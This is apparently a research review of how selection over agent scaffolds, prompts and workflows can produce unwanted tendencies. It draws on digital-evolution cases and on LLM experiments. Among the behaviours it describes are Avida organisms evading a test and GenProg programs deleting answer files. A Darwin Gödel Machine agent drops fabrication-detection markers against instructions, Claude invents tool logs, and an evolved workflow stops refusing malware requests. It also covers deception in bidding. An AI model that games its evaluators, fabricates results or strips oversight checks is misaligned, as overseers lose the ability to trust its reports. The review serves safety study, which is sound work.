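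However, a scaffold can add abilities as well as bring out those the model already has. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) analyses the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. In the paper's example, the model only looks up whether one point connects directly to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached, uses the model to check their neighbours, and continues until it finds the destination or runs out of points. Gai and colleagues prove that a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) of fixed depth and reasonable size can't solve every case of this problem if it has to answer directly or after only a short chain of reasoning. The proof relies on a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory.

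They also ran an experiment on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. A scaffold that made 85 calls to the model and merged the answers reached 43.6% accuracy. They then trained the same model on transcripts of those runs to answer in a single pass, and its accuracy levelled off near 36%. Training a 4-billion-parameter model instead closed the gap. In a separate arithmetic task, a longer chain of reasoning also made up for the lack of a scaffold. So the scaffold raised the limit on what the model could do, by roughly as much as a somewhat larger model would have. Zhang and colleagues note that Python can express any computation, so a scaffold has no limit in principle, but in these searches a language model has to write the Python.

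The cap on ability matters more for some tendencies than for others. A given model can copy a folder or restart a process, but it may be unable, in any scaffold, to find a subtle flaw in a well-built test or hide from a competent monitor.

### When the model also writes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solved the tasks and edited the agents, so a model's dispositions can affect the result through either role. A model inclined to protect the agent it runs in may do so during tasks and also write that inclination into the scaffold. Many of the variants available for selection will then have the tendency, whereas few or none will if the model avoids such behaviour in both roles.

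An editing model's habits can be very strong. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models edit small programs 300 times in a row, with no selection, and counted how many different program structures appeared. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 50 differently worded instructions, 87% of the sequences contained fewer than 20 structures. Random edits of the traditional kind produced about 143. The choice of model made a large difference. In one sequence, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 6 distinct programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. Gurkan and colleagues used a tiny language for controlling an agent on a grid and ran each combination of model and instruction only once in the comparison between models, so these figures may not carry over to Python. They do suggest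 that two searches with the same scoring rule could explore very different sets of variants because of the model that writes the edits. (In a later section, different base models also diverge under the same selection.)

Even when one model is both editor and actor, its refusals give weaker protection in the editor role. An actor that refuses 99% of the time still refuses in nearly every job, unless the scaffold prompts it repeatedly. But if the editor lapses once, the code it writes runs in every job and passes to the variant's descendants. A restart routine that the model adds in only 1% of its edits is more likely than not to appear at least once in 80 edits.

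The editing model may also have no reason to refuse. It might object to an instruction to resist shutdown but accept an issue report that the agent loses its work whenever its process ends. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every edit begins with an issue report.

The editor's behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed. In the Hyperagents system, variants can rewrite the instructions and code that produce new variants. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, call this merging of roles "optimizer–optimizee collapse" and warn that the process can then change any safety mechanism inside the agent. If the editing prompt included a rule against restart routines, a later variant might lose that rule.

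### The limit for prompts and the limit for code

The remaining limit depends on what the search is allowed to change. Lin and colleagues distinguish between text that influences the agent through the model's context and code that determines what runs and when.

In a search that changes only prompts, the fixed model and the fixed code around it set a real upper bound. Let $S$ be the set of prompts that the search can reach, and let $p(b \mid s)$ be the chance that an agent with prompt $s$ shows behaviour $b$ during a job. Then the rate of the behaviour in an evolved population can't exceed

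$$\max_{s \in S} \; p(b \mid s)$$

however strong the selection is. The bound can still be far above the rate under the starting prompt. Since nobody can test every prompt, it offers little reassurance unless refusals hold up against a determined search for exceptions.

A search over code has no such bound. It can produce a program that queries the model 200 times, divides a job between calls that each look harmless, or acts without calling the model. The search is still limited by what the mutation operator is likely to write in the number of edits available, how much ability the behaviour requires, and what the surrounding system allows the program to do. People control the last of these limits. Gideoni and colleagues found that the choice of search space can matter more than the search method. On one mathematical problem where lower values are better, every method they tried stopped at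 0.3521, but every method reached 0.3482 after they reformulated the problem. Restricting the search space should likewise reduce what selection can produce. For example, if the agent can't start processes outside its test environment, no restart routine can get around a shutdown of the whole environment.

Relying on the editing model to leave such code out would be much harder. Retry loops, backups and automatic restarts are standard in reliable software, so a model that refused to write them would be a poor choice for improving a coding agent.

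## What has selection produced in digital organisms that had no model inside?

When every agent contains a trained language model, it is hard to rule out that a new tendency came from the model. Artificial life researchers have spent decades evolving programs that contain no such model. These digital organisms are short lists of simple instructions, such as "add one" or "jump to another line", and their mutations are random errors. A person can read the whole starting program to check that a tendency is absent, instead of inferring this from trials in which it didn't appear. If the program's descendants evade a test or take processor time from their neighbours, mutation and selection must have produced the behaviour.

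Many results of this kind went unpublished because researchers treated them as bugs to fix. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them, described by the people who ran the experiments. The organisers selected for surprise from 90 submissions, so the collection is good evidence that such results occur but can't be used to estimate how often.

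### The organisms that stopped replicating during a test

Avida is a software platform for experiments on digital evolution. Its populations typically descend from a hand-written program that can copy itself and do nothing else. Avida runs organisms faster if they evolve the ability to perform certain computations on their inputs, so they copy themselves sooner.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to measure robustness, meaning how well a program keeps working after a mutation, separately from any gains in replication speed, so he tried to prevent those gains. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

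Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The test recorded no replication, so the organisms passed. In the main environment, where the inputs differed, they replicated faster than their ancestors.

He then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved that performed the speed-boosting computations only some of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. One that performed them nine times out of ten still had a one in ten chance, so if ten such mutants arose, there was a 65% chance that at least one would pass. He finally solved the problem by tracking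 replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

This is evaluator manipulation, although the test rewarded low readings rather than high ones. It also comes close to self-preservation, since the test determined which organisms survived. Lehman and colleagues compare the behaviour to playing dead in front of a predator, but it needed no awareness of danger. A mutation only had to make the copying loop depend on the input, so that it stopped for certain values. Fast replicators were deleted unless they had this dependence.

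When Ofria changed the test to try to fix the problem, the form of evasion changed to suit the new test. This is also good evidence that selection caused the evasion, because the change is hard to explain by drift or by a bias in the mutations.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Organisms in Avida copy themselves, but in GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, an outer program does the copying, as in a search over scaffolds. Versions of the faulty program that pass more tests get more offspring.

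MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping doesn't count as use.

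Another experiment scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing.

All of these programs manipulated the evaluator, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine variant that deleted the markers used to detect fabrication. None of them contained anything that could represent a test or a wish to pass it. Selection directly favoured the program that returned an empty list, because it scored better than its competitors. But the program that deleted the answer files gained little or no advantage, because the deletion gave full marks to the other programs as well. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between deleting files and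 fitness was close to zero. One accidental deletion had disabled selection for the whole population. A search over agents that share a test directory could fail in the same way without any agent having evolved a tendency to cheat.

### Code that resists change

In early experiments in evolving computer programs, the programs kept growing until they took so long to run that the search became very slow. Researchers could remove most of the added code without changing what the programs did.

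This happens because useless code protects useful code. Suppose a program has 20 instructions and needs all of them. A random change to one instruction will always hit one it needs. If the program also contains 80 instructions that do nothing, the same change hits a needed instruction only 20% of the time. The longer program scores no better, but more of its offspring work as well as it does. In another experiment, the programs' own mutation rates could evolve, and selection reduced them to zero. This helped in the short run because most mutations are harmful, but it ended further adaptation.

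Of the three tendencies, this is closest to self-preservation, which includes protecting one's code from change. It is very passive, because inert instructions don't act on anything, but it evolved in searches where an outer program did all the copying and the score didn't reward it.

A model that reads a scaffold before editing it would recognise padding, so this defence probably wouldn't work against it. The mutation-rate result may be more relevant to systems like Hyperagents, where variants can rewrite the procedure that produces new variants. A variant whose procedure made only trivial edits would have more working children than one whose procedure attempted real improvements.

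### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system that gave its programs no task and no score. As he reported in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he started with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions in a simulated computer with room for 60,000. This ancestor found its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory of that size and copied itself there. The copy then ran as a separate creature with its own simulated processor.

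Creatures compete for processor time and memory. A routine called the slicer gives each creature a short turn on the real processor. When memory is about 80% full, another routine, the reaper, starts deleting creatures, roughly oldest first, but sooner if they make many errors. A creature can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run other creatures' code. Bits flip at random, both in memory and during copying.

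One flipped bit was enough to create a parasite. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with a pattern of four instructions, and the flip turns this pattern into the one that marks the end of the program. A creature with this mutation measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying routine and can't reproduce alone. But a parasite's search for the routine extends into nearby memory, and if it finds an intact neighbour, the parasite uses that neighbour's routine to copy itself. Because the parasite is shorter than its hosts, it takes less time to copy, which gives it an advantage until they become scarce.

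Ray found that parasites typically began to appear within the first few million instructions. At his mutation rates, that particular bit should flip somewhere in a full memory about once every three or four million instructions, so the timing is roughly as expected.

Some hosts then evolved resistance to parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Other creatures, which Ray called hyper-parasites, took over the parasites' processors. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine loaded the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's location and length, and from then on that processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, and later some cheaters evolved that exploited the hyper-parasites' descendants.

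The hyper-parasites are the clearest example here of resource acquisition, since they obtained more processor time than the slicer had given them. The original parasites mainly used their hosts' code and harmed them only by competing with them, and neither kind needed a goal. The hyper-parasite's takeover depends on a jump where the ancestor had a return, and on a routine that measures the creature again after each copy.

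Ray's ancestor program already copied itself, so he had arguably built in the most important tendency. However, *Computational Life* (2024), by researchers at Google and the University of Chicago, reports that self-copying programs tend to arise even from random programs that don't copy themselves, in an environment with no explicit measure of fitness. The programs interact and modify one another, and copying can appear even without background mutations. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the computer scientist John Koza had already found self-copying programs by randomly searching Lisp programs.

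### How well the comparison with scaffolds holds

These cases show that a program can acquire a tendency that none of its parts had. Tierra's machine language has 32 instructions, and none of them resembles theft. Selection on random changes produced these tendencies without a trained model or a designer who wanted them. Whether it would do the same in a short search around a trained model depends on several differences between the two kinds of evolution.

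The most obvious difference is the amount of evolution. Avida can run a hundred thousand generations in hours (Zimmer 2005, *aliens invade east lansing*), whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine needed about two weeks to produce 80 new agents. But some of the cases above took few generations. The answer files disappeared after several generations. In Tierra, a copy takes about 800 instructions and a full memory holds about 375 creatures, so three million instructions amount to about ten generations.

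Those ten generations contained about 3,700 births, however, and the chance of a rare mutation depends more on the number of births than on the number of generations. Copying errors alone would flip the crucial bit in roughly one birth in 5,000 to 12,500. At those odds, a search with 80 births would produce the parasite about 1% of the time. More complex behaviour can take much longer to evolve. In one Avida study, only about half of the populations evolved the hardest computation, checking whether two numbers are equal. Some of those populations went through mutations that lowered fitness before they evolved it, and in two cases the drop was as much as half.

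A language model that writes the edits can make up for much of this, because it can write in one edit what random mutation would have to assemble piece by piece. For example, a check for the fixed inputs of Ofria's test would take a few lines of Python. But a model's tendencies make some edits far more likely than others, whereas random mutation is as likely to produce a cheat as an honest improvement of equal complexity. Digital evolution therefore gives little indication of which variants a model would produce.

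What selection produces also depends on who does the copying. Ray argued that whatever replicates the individuals determines what counts as fitness, and that selection by a simulator "can never be as creative as natural selection". Tierra's parasites support his argument in one respect, since they could evolve only because creatures copied themselves in a shared memory and could run each other's code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the outer loop makes every copy from an archive that the agents can't reach, so there is no copying routine for a parasite to use. But an outer loop did not stop GenProg's programs from exploiting their tests or useless code from accumulating. Tierra is therefore most relevant to agents that copy themselves in an open environment, and GenProg to agents that people breed.

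Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, recommend that robots evolving in the physical world reproduce only in a central facility, partly so that people can test new robots before releasing them. Ofria's test was this kind of checkpoint, and the organisms evolved to pass it while keeping the trait it was meant to exclude. Eiben and colleagues recognise the problem and expect that people will have to keep adjusting their controls as the robots evolve.

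The last difference is that an AI agent's evolving code relies on a trained model, which may contribute a tendency or resist one, whereas the machine instructions in a digital organism have no such bias. The model also responds to ordinary language, so adding one sentence to a prompt can change an agent's behaviour more than flipping one bit usually changes an Avida organism's. The model could therefore make a tendency either easier or harder to evolve, and experiments on programs without a model can't show which effect is larger.

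## What happens when prompts and workflows are selected around a frozen model?

Several recent experiments built agents on a trained model and changed only the text or code around it. The market simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues is the cleanest because it is the only one with a neutral control, although its agents do only harmless tasks such as arithmetic.

### A market for arithmetic

Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents had a tool for submitting an answer but no calculator. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's extended thinking, so an agent could work through the problem only in the text it wrote.

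Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. A new agent then replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

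These prices make selection severe. In the accuracy market, three wrong answers in a row bankrupt a new agent. An agent that answers correctly with probability $p$ earns on average

$$100 - 500(1-p)$$

per round, so it has to get 80% right to break even. The starting agents got about 37% right. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, and the starting agents wrote about 309.

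The agents weren't told what the market paid for, received no feedback and had no memory. The model that reworded the prompts had no information about the market either. The agents therefore couldn't plan for the market, and the model couldn't tailor its rewording to increase profits.

The averages over ten runs of each condition were:

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
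|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The most interesting result is the fall to 10%, because nothing in the token market rewarded wrong answers. The fall also took little evolution, since about two agents went bankrupt per round and a run replaced roughly 50 in total. The accuracy market replaced fewer than 20. In the last round, the average agent in the token market still wrote 60 tokens more than it could afford, so the decline might have continued with more rounds.

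### Which changes came from selection

The rise in accuracy in the neutral control may be due to chance. But if it arose because the rewording model tends to do things like add instructions to be careful, rewording alone could account for about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market.

Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared each market's final round with that of the neutral control. The accuracy market had significantly more correct answers than the control (94% against 67%, p = 0.041). The token market had far fewer correct answers (10% against 67%, p = 0.005) and used far fewer tokens (160 against 383, p = 0.002). The accuracy market's 443 tokens were not significantly more than the control's 383 (p = 0.212). They attribute the first three changes to selection but leave the cause of the fourth undecided. In the token market, selection seems to have worked against the drift,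 so comparing the market only with its own starting point probably understates selection's effect.

Accuracy fell along with token use because the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right. Across all 1,751 agents, many of them related, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, so token use statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral control (0.78), so selection didn't create it. It would probably shrink if the agents had a calculator, since short answers could then also be correct.

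The evolved prompts are easy to read. In the token market, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from just one of the 20 founders. This never happened in the neutral control.

### What the market says about instrumental tendencies

The experiment is good evidence that selecting for one trait of a prompt can change another trait that was not selected for. It is weaker evidence that selection creates something the model lacks, because the starting agents already got most answers wrong, and anyone could have made the model guess by telling it not to show its working. If a model lacks a behaviour only when no prompt in a given class produces it, this model did not lack guessing, even before selection.

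Pilgrim and colleagues also didn't measure self-preservation, resource acquisition or evaluator manipulation. Their agents couldn't run commands or save files, so they had no way to protect themselves or take anything. The token market selected against using resources. The closest result to growing resource use is the rise in token use in the accuracy market, the only change that Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute to selection.

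The terse agents look a little like evaluator manipulators, since they collected payment for worthless answers. Pilgrim and colleagues note the resemblance to reward hacking but point out that the agents never learned of any reward. The definition used here doesn't require them to know about one. The case is still borderline, because the market's flaw was that it paid for any answer, and the agents didn't have to interfere with anything to benefit from it.

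### The same selection with different models

All of these agents used one model, and an older experiment suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) applied the same selection to agents built on three different models. Each population had twelve agents using the same model, and each agent started with 10 units. In each round, one member of a pair decided how much to give to the other, who received double that amount. No pair met twice, so generosity could benefit an agent only if later partners saw its record and rewarded it. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own.

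Because every gift doubles, the agents' average wealth shows how much they cooperated. Over ten generations, average wealth rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely changed with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. One randomly chosen first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open by giving 20% of its wealth, and one from the tenth generation planned to give 6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 40% and 62%.

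The same survival rule had opposite effects, probably in part because generosity helps an agent survive only among agents that punish stinginess. In the best Claude run, selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. So the model affected which behaviour helped agents survive.

The new strategies may also have been biased. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents often gave less. In the Price equation, this difference is part of the transmission term, and it could have produced much of the divergence without selection. Vallinder and Hughes say a proper test would compare new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. The agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so some may have planned for it.

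Results varied even between runs of the same model, with cooperation failing to develop in two of the five Claude runs. The first generation gave away 44% and 47% on average in those two runs, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only above some threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish one. All three models are now obsolete, but there is no obvious reason to expect newer models to respond to selection more uniformly. So if a search produces no harmful tendency with one model, that is weak evidence that the same search would produce none with another.

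The differences widened when agents could punish each other by spending some of their own wealth to destroy twice as much of a partner's. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and became somewhat richer on average, while Gemini agents did it in 14.29% and became much poorer. Adding a tool to the scaffold can therefore help one population and harm another under the same selection.

### Hundreds of agents that imitate success

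In both experiments, a program decided what survived. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates success spreading by imitation instead, which is closer to how people might choose AI assistants in a market. Each of the 512 simulated users has an assistant that plays games in which restraint helps the group but lowers the player's own payoff. From time to time, a user compares payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and may copy the peer's model and its general attitude, either "collective" or "selfish".

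Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies, first in words and then as Python programs. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games. The programs then played the games without further calls to a model.

In groups of 64, the selfish attitude took over, and after 2,000 generations only 9% to 19% of users still had collective assistants, depending on the game. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best, these groups reached only 4% to 23%. Groups of four did better. In two of the games, 40% and 56% of their users still had collective assistants, though only 18% did in the third. Their payoffs were 57% to 91% on the same scale.

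The payoffs in one of the games help explain why group size matters. Each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all players. A contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of four, but only about 3% of it in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to group selection. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and do so well that other users copy them.

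This simulation doesn't seem to have had a neutral control. But random changes turned collective users selfish as often as they turned selfish users collective, so without selection about half of the users would have been collective on average. The low shares of collective users in the large groups must therefore come mostly from selection.

However, the researchers had instructed the models to write selfish strategies, so the tendency was present by design. Selection only chose between that attitude and another they had supplied. Users could also switch models, and in groups of 64, the selfish strategies of GPT-5.4 Mini ended up with 65% of users in one game and 80% in another. The simulation is most useful for the ecosystem setting, because whether a selfish prompt spreads depends partly on how many agents share a resource, which a test of a single agent wouldn't reveal.

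### A workflow that stopped refusing

A search can also change the workflow, the code that arranges calls to the model. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used AFlow, which keeps a tree of workflows, scores each on test problems and uses the scores to decide which to develop further. The model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The search started from a workflow that made a single call to write an answer and ran for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The researchers kept the best-performing workflow.

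They then tested the original and evolved workflows on requests for risky programs, such as malware. The evolved workflow refused 5.6% of requests, down from 36.3%, and produced harmful code for 83.1%, up from 54.4%. Nobody had selected for either change, and nothing in the evolved workflow looked dangerous. It wrote three answers independently, and an ensemble step picked one.

Shao and colleagues traced the problem to this final ensemble step, which tended to choose the more detailed answer. One request was for a program that communicates with an attacker's server. One draft only printed messages simulating the exchange, another implemented it fully, and the ensemble step chose the second. On ordinary programming problems, the more complete program is often better, so the same tendency may well have helped the workflow score highly.

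A simple calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the three drafts are independent, and the agent refuses only if all of them are refusals. Then the refusal rate should fall from 36.3% to

$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

which is close to the observed 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, though. Shao and colleagues sampled with little randomness, which makes drafts more alike than the calculation assumes, so other parts of the workflow may have contributed. If the ensemble step instead chose a refusal whenever there was one, the same calculation gives a refusal rate of about 74%, twice that of the original agent. Writing several drafts isn't dangerous in itself, so what matters is which draft the program prefers.

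Adding a safety instruction to the ensemble step had little effect. It raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%, recovering about a quarter of the loss in refusals, and reduced harmful output from 83.1% to 77.5%.

This is probably the closest of these experiments to a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine, because scores on coding tasks guided changes to the code around a fixed model. But harmful output was already common at the start, so the search made an existing behaviour more frequent. The experiment also had no neutral control. The model proposing the changes might have made many workflows combine several drafts whatever their scores, because that is a standard technique. Complying with harmful requests is also a safety failure, not an instrumental tendency. The result is mainly evidence against assuming that a model will keep refusing harmful requests if a search leaves its weights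 unchanged.

### What memory can do without selection

Shao and colleagues also found large changes in agents that only accumulated notes. They let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarise strategies from its own past attempts. With these strategies in its context, its refusal rate on the risky-code test fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its harmful output rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its weights stayed fixed, as in the workflow search, but this agent was much closer to lacking the behaviour at the start. However, the strategies came from the agent's own experience rather than from competition between scaffolds.

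Another of their tests is closer to evaluator manipulation. They wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In one case, a user had been shot, and a medical agent with such a record only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Across the models tested, agents took an action that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Without the record, no model ever did so. Telling the agents to treat their memories as references rather than rules lowered the average to 51.4%.

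Changing only the scaffold can make a model pursue good ratings instead of doing the job, even if the model did not do this when tested without memory. That test covered only 40 cases, so by the rule of three, the true rate without memory could still be as high as 7.5%. The researchers also wrote the memories themselves and chose them to make a bad action look successful, which strongly pushes the model toward that action.

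In a separate simulation, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B collected its own memories over 100 customer-service conversations. Its behaviour on ten test questions remained stable until, between conversations 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it associated refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour deteriorated abruptly. If customer ratings also decided which agents to copy, agents with such a memory would immediately be more likely to be copied. Shao and colleagues didn't simulate this copying, so their result shows how such a variant could arise but not that selection would spread it.

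### Prompts that rewrite themselves

A model can also revise a prompt repeatedly without competition between versions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested this with two agents that sold rival products and could see each other's prices but not communicate. Both used GPT-5.2 and the same strategy prompt. After each round of simulated markets, a language model read the records and rewrote the prompt, for a total of three rewrites. Each rewrite replaced the previous prompt whether or not profits had improved.

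The agents were already charging more than the competitive price before the first rewrite. Their combined profit did not change significantly afterwards, but their prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn if a monopolist set both prices (p = 0.0303). This evidence is fairly weak because Tian seems to have compared each of the three rewrites with the starting prompt, and a standard correction for three comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.09. The pattern did carry over to new markets with different demand.

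The evolved prompts contained sensible business advice that also supports collusion. For example, the second rewrite advised a seller to raise its prices when its competitor's prices drifted upward. Tian had explicitly forbidden the rewriting model to use the prompt for secret communication, but nothing in this advice is secret. The result is also hard to call a side effect, because the rewriting model was told to maximise the sellers' combined profit, and collusion is a direct way to do that. Real competitors would not normally share a prompt written for their joint benefit.

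*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the bolder claim that competition leads self-evolving agents to deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In the study, agents bid for contracts. For instance, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder meets the budget but needs 21 days, and the other meets the deadline but charges $6,500, so each has a reason to lie. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who compares their statements with their true abilities.

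The models were already deceptive before any evolution. In single-turn sessions, where each bidder made one proposal, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions when their instructions didn't mention deception, and in 90% to 98% when the instructions allowed it. Human experts largely agreed with the auditor, so these rates seem credible. They leave little room for deception to emerge through evolution.

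After one session, the bidder reflects on how it went and rewrites its own instructions once. This isn't selection either, because there is no population and no rule for discarding a rewrite that does badly. One rewrite by one bidder also can't test whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population using it can resist a small number of newcomers with any other strategy.

The bidders did win more often. When the instructions didn't mention deception, their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of sessions with a false claim rose only slightly, to 90–98%, but the share of turns with one rose more, from 36–64% to 48–78%.

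However, there are several problems with these comparisons:

- The "before" figures come from single-turn sessions, while the procedure for rewriting uses sessions of five rounds. In longer sessions without any rewriting, the first bidder's win rate already ranged from 6% to 80%, so part of the improvement may come from the change of format.
- In single-turn sessions, the win rates of the two bidders add up to at most 16%, although the client's instructions were to name one of them as the winner.
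- By the published definitions, the share of sessions and the share of turns with a false claim must be equal when a session has only one turn. For Qwen3-Max, the reported values are 88% and 52%.

Lying was not necessary for winning, either. In a smaller experiment on ten of the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every session after its guidance was rewritten to urge honesty, though about 40% of the bidders' turns under this guidance still contained a false claim. The bidding experiment therefore gives good evidence that current models readily deceive a client who decides whether they win. Selection would have plenty of deceptive behavior to act on, but Ying and colleagues didn't apply any selection.

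### How the experiments compare

No experiment here had all three of selection, a neutral control and a behaviour that was absent at the start. The table's last column refers to the unwanted behaviour that each experiment reported.

| Experiment | What varied | Selection among variants? | Neutral control? | Absent at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Yes | Yes | No, 63% of answers were already wrong |
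| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | Yes | No | No, agents already held back some of their wealth |
| Willis and colleagues | Model and attitude | Yes, by imitation | No, but symmetry implies about 50% | No, the researchers asked for selfish strategies |
| Shao and colleagues, workflow | Workflow code | Yes | No | No, 54.4% of requests already led to harmful code |
| Shao and colleagues, past feedback | Memory | No | No | Not seen in 40 cases without memory |
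| Tian | One shared prompt | No | No | No, prices were already above the competitive level |
| Ying and colleagues | One bidder's instructions | No | No | No, at least 84% of sessions already contained a false claim |

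## Have evolved agents manipulated their own evaluators?

Selection can favour evaluator manipulation more directly than self-preservation or resource acquisition. Suppose fitness is simply the score, and the score has two parts: $a$, which a variant earns by doing the task, and $m$, which it gains by interfering with the measurement. The covariance between fitness and manipulation is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a + m,\; m) = \mathrm{Var}(m) + \mathrm{Cov}(a, m)$$

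The variance is positive whenever variants differ in how much they gain from manipulation. The remaining term can cancel it only if manipulators lose, on average, as much honest score as they gain from manipulation.

So exploits should appear wherever a search can reach a flaw in its scoring. They do, although most documented cases come from searches that evolve solutions to a problem rather than agents.

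### The Darwin Gödel Machine and the missing markers

The best-documented case among agents began with a fault in the base model. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes stopped calling its tools and instead wrote both the command and an invented result as ordinary text. In one example, it wrote a log of six passing tests and explained what each had verified, though no test had run. The invented log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated it as evidence that its changes had passed, according to Sakana AI.

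Sakana AI presents this as reward hacking, but it doesn't fit the definition used here. SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished patch, so an invented log could mislead the agent without raising its score. If anything, selection should have worked against inventing logs.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the search again, for 150 rounds, to try to eliminate invented tool results by scoring agents on avoiding them. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that invents results on one task is likely to do so on others. An agent could earn up to one point per task for a log free of invented results. If the log contained none, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. To detect invented results, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in text that the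 model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself, and told it not to change the markers.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried remedies such as deleting a result from the model's text when no tool had run. That average is consistent with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third, so the problem was probably not quite solved. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second changed the log format and dropped the markers, against the instructions, so the detector had nothing to find although the model could still invent results.

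Sakana AI writes that variants removed the markers "in some cases", but it shows only this case in detail. It also reports that reviews of the changes in its experiments found "modifications focused solely on improving coding capabilities", and Zhang and colleagues are confident that the work was never unsafe. Agent 114 is in tension with both claims but doesn't flatly contradict them. It attacked nothing outside its own program, and someone reading its code for malicious behaviour could easily have taken the edit for routine tidying.

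### Who proposed the edit, and what kept it

A model wrote the edit, and the lineage record preserves every line of it. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format. This is an ordinary programming change, and it might even have been a sincere attempt to keep real tool calls apart from imitations. The model couldn't check that dropping the markers would defeat the detector, because the detector was hidden, but an instruction to leave the markers alone was a strong hint that they mattered. The record doesn't show whether the edit was a deliberate trick or a careless rewrite. Repeating the same request many times, with and without the instruction, would at least show how often the model drops the markers and whether the instruction makes a difference.

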